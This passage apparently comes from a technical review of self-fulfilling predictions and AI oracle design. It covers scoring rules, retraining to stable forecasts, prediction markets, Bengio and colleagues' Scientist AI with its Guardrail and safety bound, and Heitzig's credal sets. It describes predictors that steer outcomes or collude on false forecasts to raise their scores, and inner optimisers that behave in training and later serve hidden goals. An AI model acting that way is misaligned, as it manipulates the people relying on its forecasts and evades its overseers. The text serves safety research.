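Theorem 2 assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose one predictor knows that the standard drug cures 50 per cent of patients and the new one 25 per cent, while its rival believes and reports that the figures are 40 and 45 per cent. If the informed predictor tells the truth, the hospital uses the standard drug, and the predictor beats its rival by 0.02 under the quadratic score. If it instead says 40 per cent for the standard drug, the most favourable forecasts for the two drugs are 40 and 45 per cent, so the hospital uses the new one. The informed predictor then wins by 0.08, because the rival is more mistaken about the new drug.

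The informed predictor has the same motive as the trader who talked down wind energy to get paid for a correction about solar. Hudson worries less about unequal knowledge when both predictors are part of the same model. The dropout experiment supports this, since slightly different forecasts did not lead to dishonesty there. Models from rival companies would probably disagree more. Two copies of one model avoid that problem but make the same mistakes. If both wrongly believe that the new drug is better, both score zero and the hospital gets no warning.

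The user must also keep to the decision rule when the forecasts conflict. If one predictor gives a 1 per cent chance that an action ends in disaster and another gives 40 per cent, a user following the optimistic rule must act on the 1 per cent, which many careful people would refuse to do. But if the hospital always believed the less favourable forecast, two predictors could both keep falsely saying that the standard drug cures 20 per cent of patients. Neither would gain by correcting this, because the hospital would ignore the higher forecast.

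Hudson recognises that users may not want to discard half of the information, and proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors if the user's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, but it can fail with three or more. Suppose instead that the standard drug cures 90 per cent of patients and the new one 60 per cent, and all three predictors claim that the standard drug never works. If one switched to saying that the standard drug always works and the new one never does, the averages would be 33 per cent for the standard drug and 40 per cent for the new one, so the hospital would still use the new drug. The 2024 version proves that averaging works again if groups of predictors can coordinate. Two of the three could then correct the forecast together and gain at the third one's expense. The user can also pick one predictor at random each time and follow its forecasts.

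The predictors' scores always add up to zero, so they cannot all raise their scores by agreeing to give the same false forecast. They do not lower their scores by doing so either, since they all score zero, as they would if they were all honest. Such an agreement breaks down because each predictor can raise its own score by departing from it. If the predictors also have a goal that the score does not measure, such as a particular decision by the hospital, that incentive may not be enough to break the agreement.

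Competition between copies of one model might give them no incentive to be honest or dishonest. A predictor that expects its copy to reason the same way would also expect their forecasts to match, so it would expect to score zero whatever it announced. A predictor that values its copy's score as much as its own would have nothing to gain either, because their combined score never changes. In both cases, what the predictor announces depends on what else it learned in training.

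## Training that ignores what answers bring about

Competition between predictors changes the score so that steering earns no reward. Designers can also leave the scoring rule alone and change how training uses the outcome. They let the predictor answer, observe what happens, and then adjust it towards the answer that would have scored best with that outcome held fixed. This rewards the predictor for matching the outcome more closely, but not for making the outcome easier to match.

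A report p* that this adjustment would leave unchanged is performatively stable, the term introduced earlier. In symbols,

p* = argmax_p S(p, f(p*)),

where argmax_p means the value of p that gives the highest score. The outcome probabilities stay at f(p*) while p varies.

In the bank example, reporting that a run is certain fails this test. That report makes the probability of a run 0.946, and if that probability is held fixed, a report of 0.946 scores better. The three correct answers, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, all pass.

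### Retraining on the last result

To find a stable report, the newspaper can retrain its predictor on the outcomes that followed its last forecast:

p_{t+1} = argmax_p S(p, f(p_t)).

Here p_t is the forecast in round t. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report when the probabilities are fixed is the probabilities themselves, so p_{t+1} = f(p_t). Suppose two newspapers each cover enough similar banks to measure f(p_t) precisely. One starts with a forecast of 0.5 and the other with 0.7.

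| Round | Forecast starting at 0.5 | Forecast starting at 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 15 | 0.100 | 0.898 |

By round 15, both forecasts are correct to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Every strictly proper rule produces the same sequence, so designers can avoid the extreme stakes of the exponential rule. Neither newspaper moves towards announcing that a run is certain, although that announcement has the highest expected quadratic score.

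However, one newspaper's banks now have a 10 per cent risk of a run, and the other's have a 90 per cent risk. Retraining moves forecasts away from 0.6, as the newspaper's corrections did earlier, so first forecasts of 0.59 and 0.61 would also have led to these two results. When a forecast is close to 0.1, each round of retraining multiplies its distance from 0.1 by about 0.4. When it is close to 0.9, each round multiplies its distance from 0.9 by about 0.64.

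Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained this way could be safer, because it would be honest and would not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. Whichever fixed point it reached would still affect depositors. If no forecast is published, the risk is 0.2, and a newspaper that started from that figure would end at 0.1. For a riskier group of banks, where the risk without a forecast is 0.65, the same procedure would end at 0.9 if depositors reacted to forecasts in the same way.

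Retraining can also fail to converge. It always converges if f brings any two announcements closer together by at least a fixed proportion, but this condition can fail when readers react strongly against the announcements. Suppose a traffic service's forecast p of a jam leads to a jam with probability 1 − p. If the service starts at 0.3 and retrains on the observed frequency, its forecasts alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, although 0.5 would be correct. Smaller corrections solve this problem. If the service moves its forecast only a tenth of the way towards the observed frequency each time, the forecast goes from 0.3 to 0.34, then to 0.372, and approaches 0.5.

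Gradient training makes small corrections of this kind. When calculating each correction, programmers can hold the outcome fixed with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant. The stop-gradient affects only that calculation, so choosing training settings by total score can still reward influence, as it did in population-based training.

### Comparing forecasts with a rival, or averaging many

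No-regret learning measures a forecaster by how far its total score falls behind a hypothetical rival's. Oesterheld and colleagues choose a rival that knows what the forecaster announced and how readers will react, but not the outcome. Readers react only to the forecaster, so the rival's best report is f(p_t), the probability that results from the forecaster's announcement p_t. A newspaper that announced every month that a run was certain would fall about 0.006 further behind this rival each month, because the rival would report 0.946.

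A forecaster has no regret if its average loss to the rival shrinks to zero. The researchers prove that, under some technical conditions, this happens exactly when its average error also shrinks to zero. The forecasts need not settle on one value. A newspaper that alternated monthly between announcing 0.1 and 0.9, and so between calm and panic, would still have no regret.

The result depends on whose forecast the readers hear. Jagadeesan and others used a different definition of regret in 2022, in which the rival's reports determine the outcome. A newspaper that always announced 0.9 would have a regret of 0.072 a month against that rival, because announcing that a run was certain would have scored higher. To remove that regret, the newspaper would have to learn to steer the outcome with its forecasts.

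Prediction markets can weaken the incentive to steer by dividing influence among many traders. In the researchers' simplified market, each trader submits a forecast, which is scored with a proper scoring rule. Readers see only the average forecast, weighted by each trader's capital. A trader who supplies 1 per cent of the capital has little influence on the average, so gains little by trying to steer. At equilibrium, the upper bound on a trader's error is the bound for a lone predictor multiplied by the trader's share of the capital.

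In the bank example, a lone forecaster under the quadratic score announces a risk of 1. With ten equal traders, one equilibrium has an average forecast of 0.948 and an actual risk of 0.927. With a hundred, the average forecast is 0.907 and the actual risk is 0.904. Another equilibrium lies close to 0.1, so a market can settle on either the good or the bad outcome. If a few traders hold most of the capital, the published average can be wrong even though small traders report almost the true risk.

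### Leaving the reader's reaction out of the objective

A pure forecaster only has to match an outcome, so its designers can hold the whole outcome fixed. A system that recommends articles must also produce some results, such as readers finding what they need, so its designers need a way to count some of its effects and ignore others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this.

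They call part of the world "delicate" if designers cannot easily say what they want for it and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately. The method works as follows:

1. The designers choose the delicate part of the world, Z, and a default action, ā.
2. A causal model estimates Z_ā, the state that Z would have reached after the default action.
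3. The system scores each possible action a as if Z were equal to Z_ā, while letting the action's other effects vary.

The objective therefore excludes any gain in score that comes from changing Z. The analysis uses the same kind of arrow diagram as for the counterfactual oracle. An incentive to control Z requires a chain of arrows from the action through Z to the score, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that their objective removes every such chain.

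For the newspaper, Z is what depositors believe about the bank. If the default is to publish nothing, each forecast p scores S(p, 0.2), so the best forecast is 0.2, the same as the counterfactual oracle's answer. If the default is to repeat the last forecast, p_t, each new forecast p scores S(p, f(p_t)), as in repeated retraining. The same method can therefore lead to 0.2, 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the default and the starting point.

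Farquhar and colleagues warn that a system with no incentive to change people's beliefs may still change them systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their approach therefore requires beliefs to be stable, by which they mean that the system is unlikely to do harm by influencing them when it has no incentive to. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when others try to sway them in different directions. Proving that something is stable remains an open problem.

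Depositors' confidence is not stable in this sense. A rounding error could change the first forecast from 0.59 to 0.61, and repeated retraining would then lead to a 90 per cent risk of a run, even if nobody intended it.

The method also depends on a good causal model. Experiments can identify the effects it needs over a single step, but generally not over several. For example, a newspaper could hide one forecast from some depositors and compare their behaviour with that of depositors who saw it. To score a year of forecasts, it would need a model of how depositors' confidence would have developed over the year without the forecasts.

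### A predictor trained to explain a fixed record

Repeated retraining uses the results of each forecast to produce the next one. The Scientist AI design breaks that link within each training run. Bengio and colleagues describe its central component, the Predictor, in a July 2026 paper. The Predictor learns to explain a dataset that stays fixed throughout training, so nothing that happens after people read its answers can change how well it fits that dataset.

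The Scientist AI's training data also differ in form from those of ordinary language models, which learn to continue text and so may learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote it. Each record in its dataset is either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. A communication act records only that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, a bank's measured withdrawals on 9 March would be an observation, while a columnist's claim that the bank is insolvent would be recorded only as something the columnist wrote on 2 March.

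During training, a component called the Explainer proposes reasons for each record. For the columnist's article, one of these must be that the bank really is insolvent, and the Predictor has to give that statement a probability. Users can then ask the Predictor whether the bank is insolvent. A model that only continues text might instead answer as columnists usually do.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for converting sources into such records but do not give a finished algorithm. Their design also does not start from an existing language model, although they think adapting one could provide useful evidence about the approach.

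The training target is a Bayesian posterior,

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n).

The prior, P_0, assigns a probability to every possible causal account of the world, with higher probabilities for simpler accounts. Bayes' rule updates P_0 on D_n, a dataset of n records, to give P_n. This raises the probability of accounts that explain the records well and lowers the rest. Training minimises a loss J(Q), where Q is the trained Predictor, and J is zero only if Q gives the same probabilities as P_n.

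In this design, an answer is honest if it follows from the prior and the data, without regard to what it might bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly for a world this complex, so a trained Predictor would only approximate it.

### Treating a released answer as an intervention

The Predictor also has to forecast the effects of its own published answers. Bengio and colleagues write Q̃ for the answers that the system releases, and require the Predictor to answer questions of the form

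Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

which asks how likely y is, given x, if the system releases the answer q. The word "do" matters because newspapers usually publish alarming forecasts about banks that are already in trouble. Discovering such a forecast in an archive is therefore evidence about the bank's past. Setting the forecast to 90 per cent is not, so the intervention may change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

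The correct answers are values of f, as they were for the earlier questions about what would happen "if you were to output q". Each question has one right answer, so the training target does not require a choice among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. That choice arises only when the newspaper needs a figure to publish, and the Scaffold, the explicit code that decides which answer to release, makes it.

Learning f from a fixed dataset may be hard because the data may contain few cases of people reacting to such a system. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. They also assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past. For the newspaper, this holds only if depositors react to its AI's forecasts in ways the Predictor can learn from earlier events.

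### Selecting no model for its effects

A fixed dataset would offer little protection if developers trained many versions and kept the one whose published forecasts came true most often. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training. The loss, the rule for adjusting the model and the choice among saved versions must not reward or penalise a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are observed, predicted or desired. The Predictor may still forecast those effects, and training may correct it when its forecasts differ from P_n.

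The researchers also give a mathematical version. They consider every way of rearranging future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a rearrangement, σQ is the Predictor that results from applying it to the questions. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where ν gives the probability that training turns the Predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t at step t. Put simply, training must not favour one of two Predictors that differ only in which of two equally likely futures they would bring about. The researchers prove that P_n has the corresponding symmetry.

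One of their examples is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the announced chance of it going up is between a quarter and three quarters, that becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could therefore drive the number towards 10 by announcing three quarters whenever the number was below 10 and a quarter whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be accurate.

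Suppose the number starts at zero and the prior treats up and down alike. A consequence-invariant Predictor must then give mirror-image forecasts on either side of zero. If it announces three quarters when the number is at 5, it must announce one quarter when the number is at −5, so it cannot drive the number towards 10 from every position. It could still drive the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

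The bank example lacks this symmetry because a run and a quiet month are not equally likely, so swapping them would change the prior. The symmetry argument therefore does not prevent a Predictor from favouring one over the other. Bengio and colleagues note that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but they do not analyse this number. They also acknowledge that their mathematical requirement is hard to check by testing a model, and that its exact relation to the ban on consequence-based signals needs more work.

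### A bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

Training stops before the Predictor matches P_n exactly, and an imperfect Predictor might be dangerous. The safety theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that it is. Designers name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human control. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a limit of 0.1 would allow a 1 per cent risk to rise to about 1.1 per cent. The definition assumes that a Guardrail withholds answers predicted to raise the risk of harm, and it measures the remaining risk using P_n.

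The theorem states that

ν_t{Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

- ν_t is the probability distribution over the Predictors that training could have produced by step t. It reflects random starting values and other chance events in training.
- R_shell is a fraction measured before training. The researchers sort randomly initialised Predictors into narrow bands with similar losses and find the share of dangerous ones in each band. R_shell is the largest of these shares.
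- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within any band.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C_bad · R_shell, which is one in a million here, and the overall chance is an average of those shares.

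The comparison within bands is essential because rarity alone is no protection. Accurate networks are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them because the loss rewards accuracy. Within a band, all the Predictors have nearly the same loss, so the loss does little to steer training towards the dangerous ones.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, but it gives useful protection only if C_bad is small. In the example above, a C_bad of one billion would make the bound equal to 1, which rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if danger correlated with something else that affects training, such as gradient size.

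They argue for a small R_shell on the grounds that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety. Severe harm to 100 users might require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each user. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

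The researchers present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. A network uses the same parameters to answer many questions, so its errors are likely to be related. A Predictor that misunderstood how emotional dependence develops might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. If one Predictor in a hundred misunderstood this, the dangerous share would be about 1 per cent. The researchers reply that such a misunderstanding would conflict with the many other statements that the Predictor must keep consistent, and so raise its loss. That is a reason to expect fewer such Predictors, but it does not show how many would remain in each band.

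An appendix gives a more detailed bound for a single loss band B:

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_BΨ_B].

The last term, which provides the protection, is the effective number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, d_B, multiplied by a measure of how rare harmful patterns are, Ψ_B. The other terms allow for the possibility that training accidentally favours harmful patterns, for an unfavourable starting distribution, and for the number of different harmful patterns. The researchers expect the last term to be far larger than the others because the Predictor answers vastly more questions than any one harm involves. They acknowledge that the protection could collapse if harmful errors barely affected the loss.

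Nobody can currently calculate R_shell or C_bad. Researchers could refute a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare in a loss band by finding many of them there, but failing to find any would not prove it. Random sampling won't help much with the bands that matter most, because random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones.

The argument also depends on the Guardrail working when the Predictor is perfect. Even if every released answer adds only an acceptable amount of risk, the combined risk of thousands of answers may exceed A_safe. Bengio and colleagues assume separately that the whole series of answers is safe under P_n. With that assumption and enough computation to bring Q close to P_n, they get a simpler guarantee that does not involve C_bad. Unlike the main theorem, which covers every step of training, this guarantee covers only the end point.

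### Harms outside the argument

The argument concerns a Predictor that behaves as if it had goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and deliberate misuse by people. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact. This matters because such systems can influence each other, as the two investment firms' counterfactual oracles did. The guarantee also does not cover adversarial questions, data that someone has selected to produce a harmful posterior, or agents built on top of the Predictor, which might use accurate forecasts to pursue harmful plans.

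The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is also limited to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. It does not cover the bank run, which a single accurate announcement of 0.9 is enough to start. To prevent the run, the newspaper would have to rely on the code that chooses which fixed point to publish.

### Could goals arise inside the model anyway?

A model might learn to pursue consequences even if training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. It could develop an internal process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, which AI safety researchers call an inner optimiser, because such a process helps it explain difficult data. An inner optimiser might give accurate answers throughout training and later underestimate the danger of answers that served its goal.

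Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever causes the errors. An inner optimiser can do serious harm only by making the Predictor depart from P_n on many safety questions in a coordinated way. Predictors that do this should be rare in every loss band, and training does not reward them for the harm. The reply therefore depends on C_bad. Training might favour goal-directed networks if they learn faster or represent the data more compactly, and the dangerous share could then grow without any signal about consequences. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental connections but do not measure their strength.

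The Explainer offers some further protection. It states the reasons behind an answer in ordinary sentences, and the Predictor must assign those sentences consistent probabilities. A false safety judgement would therefore need a supporting argument that auditors could read, and inconsistencies in that argument would raise the loss. But a network may have internal representations that it cannot express in words, and the researchers concede that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting a model's knowledge.

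A related worry about the posterior itself is that the best explanation of some data might involve a hidden, malicious agent, in which case P_n would contain a model of that agent. The researchers answer that predicting an agent is different from being one. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, a posterior that reflected this evidence would predict the harm the agent might do, and the Guardrail would therefore withhold more answers.

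### When earlier answers enter later datasets

The dataset is fixed only for one training run. If the newspaper publishes forecasts for a year and then trains a new Predictor, the new records will include bank runs that the old forecasts helped to cause. The design breaks the loop between forecasts and outcomes within a training run, but the loop could then continue from one training run to the next.

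Bengio and colleagues accept that later datasets may include these events as ordinary records, but reply that the current run does not reward the Predictor for changing future data, because its loss depends only on data that already exist. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

Labelling each record with the forecast the newspaper announced should also help. Suppose the newspaper announced a 30 per cent risk for many similar banks and 24.6 per cent of them suffered runs. Simple retraining would replace 30 per cent with 24.6 per cent, and further rounds would move the forecast towards 10 per cent. With the labels, a new Predictor can learn that announcing 30 per cent leads to a risk of 24.6 per cent. The old forecasts then improve its knowledge of f without pulling its answers towards one fixed point.

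Choosing between successive Predictors is a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues say that the results of deployment must not influence which future Predictors are selected, but customers usually judge a forecaster by whether its published forecasts came true. If the newspaper replaces its Predictor whenever a competitor's has a better public record, it brings back the competitive selection described earlier, even if every training run follows the rules. To avoid this, the newspaper would have to compare Predictors on settled questions it had kept out of their training data, and ignore how well their published forecasts had done.

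## Choosing among several self-fulfilling answers

A predictor that earns nothing by influencing its readers can still face a question with several correct answers. Heitzig illustrates this with the founder of a start-up, who asks an oracle how likely the business is to succeed. The answer affects what the founder does next. A low figure might lead the founder to give up, for instance, and a high one might lead to more work and investment. If the oracle announces p, the chance of success becomes

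g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

If the founder hears nothing, the chance is 0.4.

| Announced chance of success | Chance after the announcement |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.308 |
| 0.6 | 0.542 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct if announced. As in the bank example, the requirement to be honest does not determine which one to announce, and the quadratic score rates 0.1 and 0.9 equally. But the business is nine times as likely to succeed after a forecast of 0.9 as after one of 0.1.

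Compromise answers would be inaccurate. The three correct answers average 0.6, but announcing 0.6 would produce a chance of 0.54. The chance is 0.4 if the founder hears no prediction, but announcing 0.4 would lower it to 0.31.

Heitzig worries that an oracle that chooses among the correct answers could learn to use the choice to influence events. It has more influence when more people listen to it. Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle asked to predict the stock market, where the choice of answer could affect every investor.

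### A written rule outside the predictor

The Scientist AI design takes the choice away from the Predictor and gives it to ordinary code, the Scaffold. Using the Predictor's estimates of what would follow each possible announcement q, the Scaffold looks for figures that satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

In words, the Predictor's estimate of y given x must still be q after the system releases q. For the founder, the Scaffold would find that 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 meet this condition.

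Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose among such figures by explicit criteria that people can audit. These can be the Predictor's loss on its fixed dataset, its calibration on those data, its results on fixed tests, how closely a candidate satisfies the equation above, or the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Only the harm estimates can break a tie between correct answers, such as the three figures in the earlier bank example. The loss, calibration and test results describe the Predictor, which is the same whichever figure the Scaffold releases, and all three figures satisfy the equation exactly. If the designers of the newspaper's system name a bank run as the harm to avoid, the Scaffold announces 0.1 rather than 0.6 or 0.9.

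The Guardrail then checks the chosen figure. Let H be the harmful event that the designers have named and c the context of the question. The Guardrail calculates how much releasing q would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer:

Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | c, q released) − logit Q(H | c, no answer)},

where logit p is the log-odds of p. If Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers set in advance, the system withholds the answer. In the bank example, the risk of a run is 20 per cent if the newspaper publishes nothing, so its log-odds are −1.39. With an illustrative α of 0.5, the Guardrail would decide as follows:

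| Candidate answer | Log-odds of a run if released | Excess over no answer | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0 | Release |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.79 | Withhold |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.58 | Withhold |

Measuring changes in log-odds makes the check sensitive to rare disasters. Doubling a risk from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 to its log-odds, as does raising a risk from 20 to 33 per cent. If the check limited the increase in probability instead, the first change would barely count.

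The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risks, as hiding readmission warnings did for the hospital. In such cases, a Guardrail that withholds more answers is not necessarily safer.

Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting the combined risk of many answers by dividing a total risk allowance among them, either equally or by tracking how much has been used. Designers would first have to establish how the effects of single answers add up, which they leave open.

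### When no answer is correct

Some questions have no fixed point. One is the simplified epidemic described earlier, in which officials prevent the outbreak only if the forecast risk is above 0.5. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues say the Scaffold can release the probability with approximately the smallest residual, which is the gap between the announced probability and the event's probability after the announcement.

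This rule does badly in the epidemic example. A forecast q of 0.5 or less leads to an outbreak, so its residual is 1 − q, which is smallest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. Any higher forecast prevents the outbreak, so its residual is q, which is more than 0.5. The rule therefore selects a forecast of exactly 0.5, as the quadratic score did, and the outbreak happens.

The Guardrail would not stop the forecast of 0.5, because a check of this kind only catches answers that cause harm, and this one fails to prevent it. Officials who receive no forecast do not impose distancing, so the outbreak is just as certain without the forecast. The forecast therefore adds no risk compared with silence, and Δ is zero.

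If the written rule put reducing predicted harm ahead of reducing the residual, the Scaffold would announce a figure above 0.5 and prevent the outbreak. The published forecast would then be false by the Scaffold's own calculation. Bengio and colleagues accept both criteria without ranking them, so whoever writes the rule must decide whether accuracy or safety comes first. Conditional forecasts would avoid the dilemma for this question.

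### Someone has to define harm

A rule based on predicted harm needs a definition of harm, but people build predictors partly because values are hard to specify. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people, calling it a very difficult normative question that they do not resolve. They add that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

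They reply that H does not have to be that good. Training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding H, so training does not optimize the Predictor to find loopholes in the definition. H affects only the Guardrail and the analysis of the system's safety. Designers can also write H in ordinary language. If the wording has several plausible readings, the Predictor is supposed to give weight to each, so that a dangerous reading raises the estimated harm.

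The reply is convincing when the Scaffold compares only three candidates, 10, 60 and 90 per cent, because a loophole in the definition of a bank run is then unlikely to matter. It is weaker when the Scaffold compares a million drafts of a written report and keeps the one with the lowest predicted harm, because this amounts to a search for loopholes in the definition, even though the search happens outside the Predictor.

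A sound definition of H can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose, for the start-up, that H is the founder losing their savings. After hearing 0.9, the founder invests everything and loses it one time in ten. After hearing 0.1, the founder invests nothing and keeps their savings, but the business fails nine times in ten. A rule that minimises H therefore selects 0.1. To avoid this, the designers would have to weigh the value of a successful business against the loss of savings, which would mean specifying values in general rather than just listing disasters.

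The written rule has the advantage that people can read it and object to it. If the same preference for 0.1 had formed inside a neural network, the founder could not have discovered it.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes removing the choice. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, called a credal set. A rule determines this set based only on which sets contain which others.

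Let C be the announced set and f(C) the probability of success once the founder has heard it. The empty set, ∅, stands for an answer that contains no information, so f(∅) is the baseline of 0.4. An obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C, so that the announced set contains the true probability. But "somewhere between 0 and 1" always passes that test. Heitzig therefore asks for strong self-consistency:

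C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side is the set of probabilities that would result from announcing C, any part of C, or nothing. The equation therefore means that whichever of these the oracle announced, the resulting probability would be in C, and that every probability in C would result from at least one of these announcements.

Including the parts of C lets us apply the Knaster–Tarski theorem. If F(C) denotes the right-hand side, then enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set has all the parts of a smaller one. The theorem guarantees that any map with this property has a smallest fixed point, provided that the sets form a complete lattice, meaning that any collection of them has a largest set inside all of its members and a smallest set around all of them. For sets of probabilities, these are the intersection and the union.

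The proof uses the collection of all sets C for which F(C) ⊆ C, which includes at least the whole range from 0 to 1. Let M be the intersection of these sets. M lies inside each C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), and therefore inside C. Since this holds for every C, F(M) lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also in the collection, and M lies inside it. M and F(M) are therefore equal, so M is a fixed point. Every other fixed point is also in the collection, so none is smaller than M.

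The smallest set exists even when readers don't react smoothly and no single forecast is correct. It is never empty, because f(∅) belongs to every fixed point. If nobody reacts to the answer, f always equals the baseline, so the set contains only that number, which is the ordinary forecast.

### Building the smallest set

To find the smallest set, the oracle starts from the empty answer and applies F repeatedly. This requires an assumption about how the founder reacts to a set. In Heitzig's example, the founder looks only at its range. If the range has midpoint m and width w, then

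f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)·g(m) + 0.6w·0.4.

A single figure has zero width, so the founder reacts to it as in the table above. A wide range is unsettling and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. The first rounds go as follows:

1. The empty answer has only itself as a part, and f(∅) = 0.4, so the first set is {0.40}.
2. Announcing 0.40 would lead to a chance of 0.31, so the second set is {0.31, 0.40}.
3. Announcing 0.31 would lead to 0.23. Announcing both figures gives a midpoint of 0.354 and a width of 0.092, which leads to 0.27. The third set is {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40}.
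4. The parts of that set produce eleven different figures, from 0.17 to 0.40.

The figures approach 0.1 but do not reach it in any finite number of rounds. Heitzig therefore works with closed sets, which include the limits their members approach. If f is continuous, the iteration then leads to the smallest closed set.

For the founder, that set fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and includes sparse, separate points above it, such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It contains the correct answer 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because repeated corrections move any figure below 0.8 down to 0.1 and any figure between 0.8 and 0.9 up to 0.9. The baseline of 0.4 is below 0.8, so an iteration that starts there never reaches either optimistic answer.

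Heitzig also describes an even-handed version, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling single figure. For the founder, this set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

The smallest set runs from 0.10 to 0.40, with gaps. Its midpoint is 0.25 and its width is 0.30, so the founder's chance of success after hearing it is about 0.22. After hearing the even-handed set, the chance is about 0.41. Both answers are correct, because each set contains the probability that results from hearing it. But the smallest set nearly halves the founder's chance of success compared with saying nothing, while the even-handed set barely changes it.

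### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A range with gaps and stray points is awkward to report. If the oracle may report only intervals, the smallest self-consistent answer has a simple description under two conditions:

- The reaction g to a single figure is continuous, and a higher announcement never leads to a lower probability.
- Announcing a range never leads to a probability outside the span of those that its individual figures would produce. Heitzig calls this "no-overshoot".

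The interval then runs from the baseline a to p*, the limit of a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. The oracle can follow this one sequence instead of examining sets of figures. Repeated retraining with the baseline as its first forecast would produce the same sequence, but it would publish each figure in turn, whereas this oracle calculates them all and reports the interval they cover.

In the bank example, the newspaper would announce a risk of 10 to 20 per cent, which is brief enough to print and narrow enough to be useful, provided that depositors do not overshoot. In the founder example, the smallest interval is 0.10 to 0.40. The founder does overshoot for some ranges. For example, a range of 0.98 to 1 leads to a chance of 0.941, whereas any single figure in that range would lead to at least 0.945. But this happens far from 0.10 to 0.40 and does not change the smallest interval.

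Heitzig rejects the alternative of extending the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable equilibrium. If the founder's baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable equilibrium would be 0.9, so the oracle would announce 0.6 to 0.9. But announcing 0.6 alone would lead to 0.54, which is outside that interval, and further corrections would lead to 0.1.

Real questions often have more than two possible outcomes. For these, the method uses convex shapes instead of intervals, and Heitzig shows that a finite list of shapes is enough. If an answer consists of d numbers, a list with precision setting k contains a shape within 3d/k of every convex answer. The oracle rounds outwards, so its answer is never more precise than the exact one. The calculation always ends, but the worst-case limit on its length can be enormous. For three numbers and an error of 0.01, k must be 900 and the limit is about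 28 quadrillion rounds, though actual cases may need far fewer.

### What the rule cannot take care of

Heitzig's proposal comes from a 2026 preprint that may not yet have been peer reviewed. The preprint supports the proposal with proofs and a worked example about an invented founder, but doesn't test it with real readers or a trained oracle.

The answers may be too wide to help. A founder who is told that the chance of success is between 10 and 90 per cent learns almost nothing, and the forecast barely changes that chance. The problem is worse in the epidemic example. Without a forecast the outbreak is certain, so the iteration starts at {1}. Announcing a probability of 1 leads to distancing, which lowers the probability to 0, so the next set is {0, 1} and the iteration stops. If the answer has to be an interval, it is the whole range from 0 to 1. Heitzig argues that researchers can still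 learn something about the question from such a vacuous answer, because the smallest set covers the whole range only if every self-consistent set does. But the answer doesn't help officials decide whether to impose distancing.

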